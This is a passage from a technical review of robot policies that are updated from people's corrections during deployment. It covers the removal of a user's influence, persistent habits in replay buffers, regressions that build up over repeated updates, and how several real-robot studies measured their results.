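B pushed upward, but the recorded action was −0.016, which still points down, toward the gap that A prefers. If A had never been there and the robot had moved straight ahead, B would have produced +0.012. Deleting A's data doesn't change the value recorded in B's data.

A's influence can pass through several people. If training copied each correction perfectly, C's nudge would start from −0.016 and produce 0.0008, compared with 0.0204 without A. Each correction would shrink A's effect to 70% of its previous size, leaving about 17% after five. Actual updates copy corrections imperfectly and include older data, so the influence won't fade at this exact rate.

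The table compares both kinds of correction in Pathak and Krishna's experiments. The last two columns show the share of the removed user's original influence that remained beyond what random variation makes unavoidable. Zero is the best result to expect, though replay can fall slightly below it because it exactly reproduces the sessions before the user's first one.

| Task | Corrections | Distance after replay, in noise floors | Excess influence after replay | Excess influence after one-pass retraining |
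|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery2D | Takeover | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Delivery2D | Partial, α = 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Arm3 | Takeover | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Arm3 | Partial, α = 0.3 | 1.69 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

On Delivery2D, replay left the robot too far from its target for every tested α from 0.2 to 0.6, and no other method solved the problem. Replay succeeded at 0.1, where the users probably change the robot so little that there is hardly anything to remove. It also succeeded at 0.8 or more; at 0.8, little of the robot's own action remains in the record.

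Trying to repair the records by adding B's logged push to what the replayed robot would have done worked worse than plain replay at every strength. The rebuilt correction keeps the full force of B's push, although B would have pushed less hard against a robot that wasn't heading for the low gap. Using each user's true wishes, which are known only in a simulation, removed 43 to 64% of the excess match with the removed user's preferences for α up to 0.3, but the robot's actions overall barely got closer to the target.

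Partial corrections can still be the better way to teach a robot. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared takeovers with a method that continuously blends the person's and the robot's commands. When two of the researchers gave the corrections, blending led to 50% success at scooping almonds and 70% at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% for takeovers. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but blending was ahead after every round on both tasks. When novices gave the corrections, takeovers lowered success at the almond task to zero, while blending improved it.

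On average, the robot supplied half of the blended action with the experts and 57% with the novices, which is within the range where replay failed. Smith and colleagues suggest that blending helps because the motion stays smoother and closer to the training data. If so, the robot's share both carries earlier teaching forward and protects the policy from clumsy human input. They also restarted every round of training from the base policy, using all the data collected so far. This prevents one round's weights from affecting the next, but the recorded actions still reflect what the robot had learned by then.

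### A habit that outlasts its teacher

The simplest response to a harmful user is to stop taking their corrections and continue with everyone else's. Pathak and Krishna found that this quickly removed the most harmful habit the robot had learned from H. After two more rounds on Arm3, the robot put the object where H wanted it in 7% of attempts, compared with 15% for a robot trained without H. On Delivery2D, the habit fell within eight rounds to the level of a robot trained without H.

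H's preferred route was harder to remove, even though all the remaining users wanted the other gap. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the robot used H's gap than the counterfactual robot did.

| Rounds without H | H's corrections stay in the buffer | H's corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 |

The habit persisted at 15% of its original strength because the replay buffer kept supplying H's corrections. If H gave 4 of the 12 stored sessions and training samples them evenly, H's corrections make up about 8% of each batch, and still 3.6% after the other teachers add 16 more sessions. Meanwhile, the robot chooses the wrong gap less often, so the other teachers correct it less often, which probably explains why the habit stopped fading.

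Old corrections don't always have this effect. When the remaining users disagreed about the gap, H's habit disappeared even though the old data remained. With partial corrections at α = 0.3, the habit started at only 17 points and disappeared within two rounds, as long as users noticed every violation. So a weak correction can leave a weaker habit, even though the correction itself can be harder to remove from the records.

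The same problem could arise with a single user who changes her mind. Suppose the owner of the shelf robot teaches it to cross the living room slowly while her child is learning to walk. Two years later she wants it to move quickly again, but her old corrections are still in the buffer. A developer who keeps old data to prevent forgetting would need a way to mark some of it as out of date.

Even a successful repair may leave the robot moving differently from one that never learned the bad habit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained a real robot arm to move a cup using 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place. A targeted edit of the trained policy restored success to 18 of 20 attempts, compared with all 20 after retraining without the bad demonstrations. But at the moments that mattered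 most, the edit closed only about a quarter of the gap between the faulty policy's actions and those of retrained policies. A statistical test could also still perfectly identify which demonstrations the policy had trained on. The demonstrations all came from one fixed data set, so successive corrections could make removal even harder.

### Tracing a change to a person

If the home robot has become slow everywhere, its owners may want to know whose corrections caused this. Pathak and Krishna tested whether a complete log of updates is enough to find out. Six users with random preferences corrected the Delivery2D robot in three sessions each. Pathak and Krishna defined a user's true influence on a behaviour as how much it changed when they reran the deployment without that user. They then tried to rank the users by influence using only the log, replaying it with each user removed in turn.

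They scored the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which for six users is

1 − Σd² / 35,

where d is the difference between a user's true and estimated rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings score 0 on average.

The correlation was 0.56 for the share of trips through the low gap but only about 0.1 for average speed, so the log was almost useless for finding out who had made the robot slower. Across the three behaviours studied, replay averaged 0.25 with takeovers and 0.32 with partial corrections. Counting the corrections that pushed in the relevant direction scored 0.24 and 0.25 without any training, whereas replay took about 18,000 training steps.

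Replay was better at identifying the most influential user, doing so in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 17% for counting or guessing. It also identified H as the most influential of three users in 85 to 95% of runs. A log may therefore be useful for identifying someone who is ruining the robot's work, but it is a poor basis for settling a disagreement about the robot's speed. Some of the error may come from the reference values, because each true influence was based on one noisy rerun. The researchers didn't measure how much this mattered.

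Tracing influence seems easier in a fixed data set. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a robot's expected success would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, selected this way, matched the best policies on a simulated benchmark. But the derivation assumes that training has found the parameters that best fit all the demonstrations together, which isn't true for a robot whose latest session counts for more.

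### What could build up over twenty updates

Even rare side effects become likely if there are enough updates. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of causing a regression that nobody notices. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 updates is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep the total chance at 5%, each update would need a chance of about 0.26%. The 5% is invented, and the updates are probably not independent.

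Regressions may have a common cause, such as an arm that tilts the cup whenever someone pushes the arm down. Suppose that in one home out of ten, half of all updates cause a regression, and in the other homes none do. The average is still 5% per update, but only about 10% of homes experience a regression in 20 updates, and those homes have about ten each. Dependence between updates can also increase the risk. Each update starts from the weights the last one left, and in reinforcement learning, Tang and Berseth argue, the disturbance from one update can bias the next.

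Later updates can also undo earlier damage. *F4R* (2026) describes a robot system that retrains on situations reconstructed from its own failures. Its success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after the first update, then rose to 90% after the second. The initial drop may have been chance, but it matters whether one counts all regressions that ever occurred or only those that remain. If each later update had a one-in-five chance of repairing each regression, the chance that at least one remained after 20 updates would be about 22%, instead of 64% without repairs. However, the system in *F4R* detects its failures, whereas any repair of an unnoticed regression would be accidental.

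Testing each update before adopting it should lower the risk. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports using this approach on a real robot. On one task, the system adopted an update that raised the success rate from 35% to 70%. On another, the new policy failed several test runs, so the system restored the old one and the success rate stayed at 40%.

When such a test tolerates small losses, it matters which earlier version each new one is compared with. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated diagnostic software with two measures of accuracy and a permitted loss of 5 percentage points. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was within the permitted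 loss compared with the version before it, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates, which would add up to 12.5 points after 20 updates. A rule that compared each version only with the latest approved one consistently allowed this decline.

Comparing each new version only with the original wasn't a good solution either, because later improvements could be lost. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and this blocked few useful updates. The robot system that allowed each task to lose one success in five test runs had no such protection. A developer could add it by keeping every approved version's results for success, speed and path, and testing each new policy against all of them.

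## Robots and other systems updated from real feedback

Researchers who train physical robots on real people's corrections usually judge an update by whether the robot got better at its task. Several systems have improved quickly by that measure, but much less is known about what else changed in their behaviour.

### Deploy, intervene, retrain

Most of these systems use some version of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the original method, an expert gives the right action for situations the robot's own actions led to, and the robot trains on these answers along with all the earlier data. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) explains that with real robots, a person usually watches the robot and takes over instead.

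*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, an early example. A robot arm first learns a task from a small number of demonstrations. It then works while an operator watches and takes over whenever the robot seems about to fail. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on all the data collected so far. The researchers ran three rounds of this on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods.

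Sirius gives the recorded actions different weights in training. The weight of an action in class c is

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Interventions get half of the training. The 15 actions before each intervention get none, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already making its mistake. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions get the rest. The shares of the data in this example are invented.

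| Class | Share of data | Share of training | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Robot's own actions | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Actions just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Here, one action by the operator counts about 14 times as much as one by the robot. This helps corrections take effect quickly, but the robot's own actions, which show what nobody wanted to change, lose most of their influence. In both simulated tasks, performance was best when interventions made up half of the training and got worse above that. The researchers think a larger share makes the training data too uniform.

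In one task, they also tried storing only 500 of more than 3,000 recordings. The best rule was to delete the recordings with the fewest interventions first. It matched or beat keeping everything on task success, and training converged twice as fast. The rule looks risky for side effects, because it deletes the uneventful runs in which the robot did everything acceptably. The researchers compared only success, so their results don't show whether side effects increased.

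On the real tasks, the researchers report a 27% higher success rate than earlier methods. Operators had to intervene less from round to round. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the researchers first picked the best of five checkpoints in a short trial. Only one operator supervised each task, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits.

### Updating during use

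In Sirius, the robot keeps the same policy for a whole round. Many later systems also train in separate phases, including RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. TIDE updates the policy while people are still using the robot, publishing new weights after every five successful episodes. Gu and colleagues tested TIDE on a real two-armed robot with four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. Each session took less than an hour.

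In the bit-insertion session, a few corrections made up a large share of the training samples. The operator took over for 1,432 of 38,839 recorded steps, or about 48 seconds out of 21.6 minutes. New data make up five-sixths of the training samples, and TIDE balances human and robot actions within them, so those 48 seconds supply roughly 42% of all samples by the end of the session. The network is also always set to act as it would under the label "human" when it runs the robot. Only the takeovers and the original demonstrations carry this label, so the takeovers provide about 70% of the examples for that mode. If the operator gripped harder or approached from a different side during the takeovers, the policy had many chances to learn to do the same.

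The labels seemed to help. With them, the robot reached 32 of 40 milestones in 20 attempts at the task, compared with 26 without labels and 27 when training used only the human part of the new data. These are small differences from one task, but they fit the idea that a robot benefits from training on what it already does well.

Updating during use did not clearly lead to a better final policy. Gu and colleagues also collected corrections while keeping the starting policy fixed, then trained on them afterwards for the same number of steps. TIDE completed the same number of attempts as this method on one task and one or two more out of 20 on the others. TIDE's advantage is that the robot improves during the session. But the bit-insertion session produced about eight versions of the policy in under an hour, and the procedure has no separate step for testing a version before the robot uses it.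 Collecting corrections with a fixed policy produces one new version, which a developer could test properly.

The share of time under human control also fell during that session. Gu and colleagues warn that this share doesn't measure how well the robot works alone, and that something other than learning may have caused part of the drop. It is an even weaker measure of side effects, since people mostly step in when a robot stalls.

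### Corrections that helped in other rooms

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects corrections without moving a robot. A person holds a gripper with a phone attached, and the phone draws the policy's planned path over the camera image. If the path looks wrong, the person demonstrates a better one by hand. A server trains the policy on equal amounts of original demonstrations and corrections, and sends out new weights every 100 training steps. Within minutes, the person can see how the plan has changed.

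One of their experiments comes close to measuring spillover. The researchers trained a real robot to sort coloured blocks in four rooms, using 25 demonstrations from each. They then added corrections from either one room or all four. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Corrections added | Room 4 | Other three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 12 from room 4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 48 from room 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
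| 12 from each room | 0.81 | 0.93 |

With 48 corrections from room 4, the score rose by 0.34 there and by an average of 0.21 in the three rooms where nobody had corrected anything. About 60% of the improvement carried over, which is good evidence that spillover from real corrections can be large and useful. It is weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because the average could hide a decline in one room, and the score counts only blocks grasped and put into the right boxes in the right order.

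Corrections can also worsen performance on the task they are meant to improve. In towel folding, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 after an expert watched videos of the robot's failures and recorded corrections. When people could see the current policy's plan while correcting it, the score rose to 0.88 instead. Fang and colleagues suggest that seeing the plan keeps people from recording misleading recoveries. The towel-folding drop resembles the one in RECALL, where training on narrow recovery data harmed the corrected tasks, but the cause here isn't established.

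Fang and colleagues considered speed when they designed the system. The policy's input covers only the current moment, so it doesn't include the unsteady speed of human hands. But the policy still learns speed from the recorded movements it is trained to produce, which the researchers slowed to a third of their original speed to suit the robot. They didn't report whether corrections made the robot faster or slower.

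### From 7% to 80% in two rounds

*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement over repeated rounds. Its robot has two arms on a mobile base and first learns from recordings of people doing the task while wearing a headset and holding matching grippers. The recordings show how a person moved but not how hard they pushed, so the robot averaged only 6.8% progress on folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket. Average progress rose to 50.7% after one round of corrections and 79.8% after two, with 60 corrected attempts per task in each round.

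Progress differs from success because a robot gets partial credit for completing the first few stages of a task. The researchers say progress rises steadily because a robot that learns one stage reaches the next, where people can then correct what goes wrong. With 20 trials per task, a gain this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the result provides little evidence about regressions because the starting policy, at 6.8%, did almost nothing right that an update could have broken. The second round is more informative because the robot had skills by then that it could lose, but the researchers report only the average, not whether any attempt or stage got worse. Each task also had its own policy, so learning to fold boxes could not have affected any other task.

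Their comparison of training data is more directly relevant to spillover. After each round, they trained a new policy from scratch on the original demonstrations and data from every round so far. One version used the complete corrected attempts, and another used only the parts in which the operator was in control.

| Robot data added to the demonstrations | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
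| Complete attempts | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Interventions only | 47.3% | 69.8% |

The difference grew from 3 to 10 points. This may be partly because the complete attempts contain more data, but they also contain the parts that the operator saw no need to change. By the second round, the robot was doing more of the task acceptably, so those parts probably mattered more. Sirius reduces the influence of the same kind of data.

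### Four ways to apply the same corrections

Xu and colleagues compared several methods on a real robot arm that had to flip up books lying on a shelf and fit a thin belt around two pulleys. The starting policy had learned each task from 150 demonstrations and succeeded in 40% of attempts with the books and 20% with the belt. The researchers then collected 50 corrected episodes per task with each of three correction methods, and tested every resulting policy in 20 trials.

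Retraining from scratch on all the data changed the success rate little. Averaged over the correction methods, it fell by 2 percentage points on the books and rose by 5 on the belt. The robot moved steadily, but the researchers think the 150 demonstrations outweighed the 50 corrections. Corrections can still help when they are a small share of the data. In Pixel-UMI, corrected attempts made up a similar share of the recordings after two rounds (23% for the box and 31% for the jacket) and helped a lot, probably because the original demonstrations lacked information that only the robot could supply.

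Fine-tuning on the corrections alone was much worse, and success fell by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt. The simulated experiments on forgetting showed the same pattern, but here it occurred on a real robot and in the corrected task itself. The fine-tuned arm moved unsteadily and soon reached situations it had never seen.

The researchers' own method freezes the old policy and trains a small second network, called a *residual policy*, to adjust its output:

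final movement = old policy's movement + adjustment.

To collect data for the new network, a person holds a handle on the arm and pushes while the old policy keeps running. The computer stores the policy's command and the person's adjustment separately, which keeps the old policy's behavior out of the correction. Storing only the combination would mix the two. The new network also reads a force sensor and sets how hard the arm should press. The success rate rose by 60 percentage points to 100% on the book task, and by 50 points to 70% on the belt task.

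Freezing the old policy explains only part of this gain. Without force sensing, the small network completed 35% of attempts with the books, slightly less than the starting policy. So on that task, the gain seems to have come from the force sensor.

Freezing the policy doesn't prevent spillover either, because the second network can make adjustments anywhere. Xu and colleagues note that this network can make bad adjustments where nobody corrected the robot, so they also train it on uncorrected moments, with zero as the right adjustment. For the home robot, this would mean recording the open floor as a place where the owner wanted no change. If that failed, switching off the second network would restore the old policy exactly. After ordinary fine-tuning, this is possible only if someone kept a copy.

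A smaller test with the books gave the most worrying result for repeated correction. The researchers trained the second network on 20 episodes and then updated it three times, after every ten more, instead of training it once on all 50. The person had to make larger and larger corrections, and with the final policy the real robot failed every time because it inserted its fingers too high. Training once on the same amount of data gave 100% success. This was one sequence of updates on one task, and update frequency alone can't be the cause, because TIDE improved with far more frequent updates.

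### Steering without changing the weights

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, leave a VLA entirely unchanged and store each correction as a short program. When a person takes over, they also say why, for example that the mug should stay upright when the robot puts it on a plate. A model that understands images and text then writes a cost with three parts:

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task).

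The gate is 1 where the correction applies and 0 elsewhere. The correction term measures how badly the robot is violating the correction, and the task term, weighted by λ, favours movements that still complete the task. While the robot works, the system checks whether the gate is 1 and the violation exceeds a threshold. If both are true, it predicts the results of several possible movements, mostly suggested by the VLA, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

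For the shelf robot, the gate could be "within a metre of the glassware" and the correction term could be any speed above 0.2 metres per second. The gate would be closed on the open floor, so the robot would drive there as before. This is very close to what the owner asked for, provided the program has the right gate. If the gate were "in the living room", the robot would still cross the whole room slowly, but someone could read the program and see why.

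In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the steered robot succeeded in 21 of 25 test scenes (84%) after 8 corrections, while a fine-tuned one succeeded in 7 (28%). According to the paper's text, both methods received the same number of corrections, but a figure caption lists three times as many for fine-tuning. The gap is large either way, but the fine-tuning used only the interventions, which is the weakest way to fine-tune, and the steering used the simulator's own physics to predict what each movement would do.

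Predictions are rougher on a real robot, but steering still averaged 61.0% progress across three real tasks with only three to six corrections each, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

The threshold could also cause side effects. Bahety and colleagues set it to the lowest violation recorded just before any takeover, so that the system reacts to every case a person corrected. If the owner stepped in twice when the robot passed the shelf at 0.4 metres per second and once, nervously, at 0.22, the threshold would be an excess of only 0.02 metres per second, and the robot would respond to harmless variations in speed. This could well happen, because people sometimes correct robots unnecessarily. When the researchers steered the robot toward a known failure in ten new scenes, the system recognised and prevented it every time, but they did not report how often it reacts when nothing is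 wrong.

| Method | What changes | Result on real robots | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data | The whole policy | −2 and +5 points of success | Speed of training, and it needs the original data |
| Fine-tuning on corrections alone | Most of the policy | −30 and −15 points of success | Much of what the robot could do |
| Small correcting network with force sensing | An added network | +60 and +50 points of success | Reliable repeated updates, and it needs a starting policy that works at least 10 to 20% of the time |
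| Steering by stored corrections | No weights | 61% progress, against 35% for the next-best method | Corrections about force, and movements missing from the available choices |

The first three rows come from the same tasks, so they can be compared directly. The last row uses different tasks and a different measure, so the table can't show whether steering works better than a correcting network.

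### What deployment studies measure

All six studies measured how well the robot did the task that people were correcting. The table shows what else they reported.

| Study | Main result | Human effort | Robot's completion time | Smoothness of the robot's motion | Behaviour nobody corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Sirius | Success | Share of steps under human control | No | No | No |
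| Gu and colleagues, TIDE | Progress and completion | Share of steps under human control | No | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, RoboPocket | Task score | Time needed per correction | No | No | Same task in other rooms |
| Liu and colleagues, Pixel-UMI | Progress | No | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues, residual policy | Success at each stage | No | No | Described but not measured | No |
| Bahety and colleagues, steering | Success or progress | Number of corrections | No | No | Same tasks in other scenes |

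None of these studies reports whether the updated robot became slower or faster, gripped harder, or lost the ability to do a different task. In most cases it could not have lost another task, because the researchers trained a separate policy for each one. A household robot with one policy for everything would not have this protection. The studies therefore provide good evidence that real corrections can improve a robot quickly, but almost no evidence about how often those corrections cause regressions elsewhere.

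Some evidence suggests that this training changes how robots move. When Xu and colleagues trained the correcting network on takeovers instead of gentle pushes, the arm sometimes made large, jerky movements that nobody had deliberately taught it, such as pulling the belt forcefully above the pulley. The researchers noticed these movements because they made the task fail. Jerky movements that did not harm the task would not have shown up in their results.

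Some systems could reinforce such changes. TIDE also trains on the robot's own actions in successful episodes, so if the robot crossed the living room slowly but succeeded, the next update would use that crossing as an example. TIDE's separate label for the robot's actions may limit this reinforcement, but Gu and colleagues did not test for it. They also say they did not examine long-term retention or differences between repeated sessions.

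Gu and colleagues tested every policy from the same set of starting positions, as did Xu and colleagues, so both teams could count broken episodes without extra trials. They could also compare speed and path by saving the arm positions their controllers already track.
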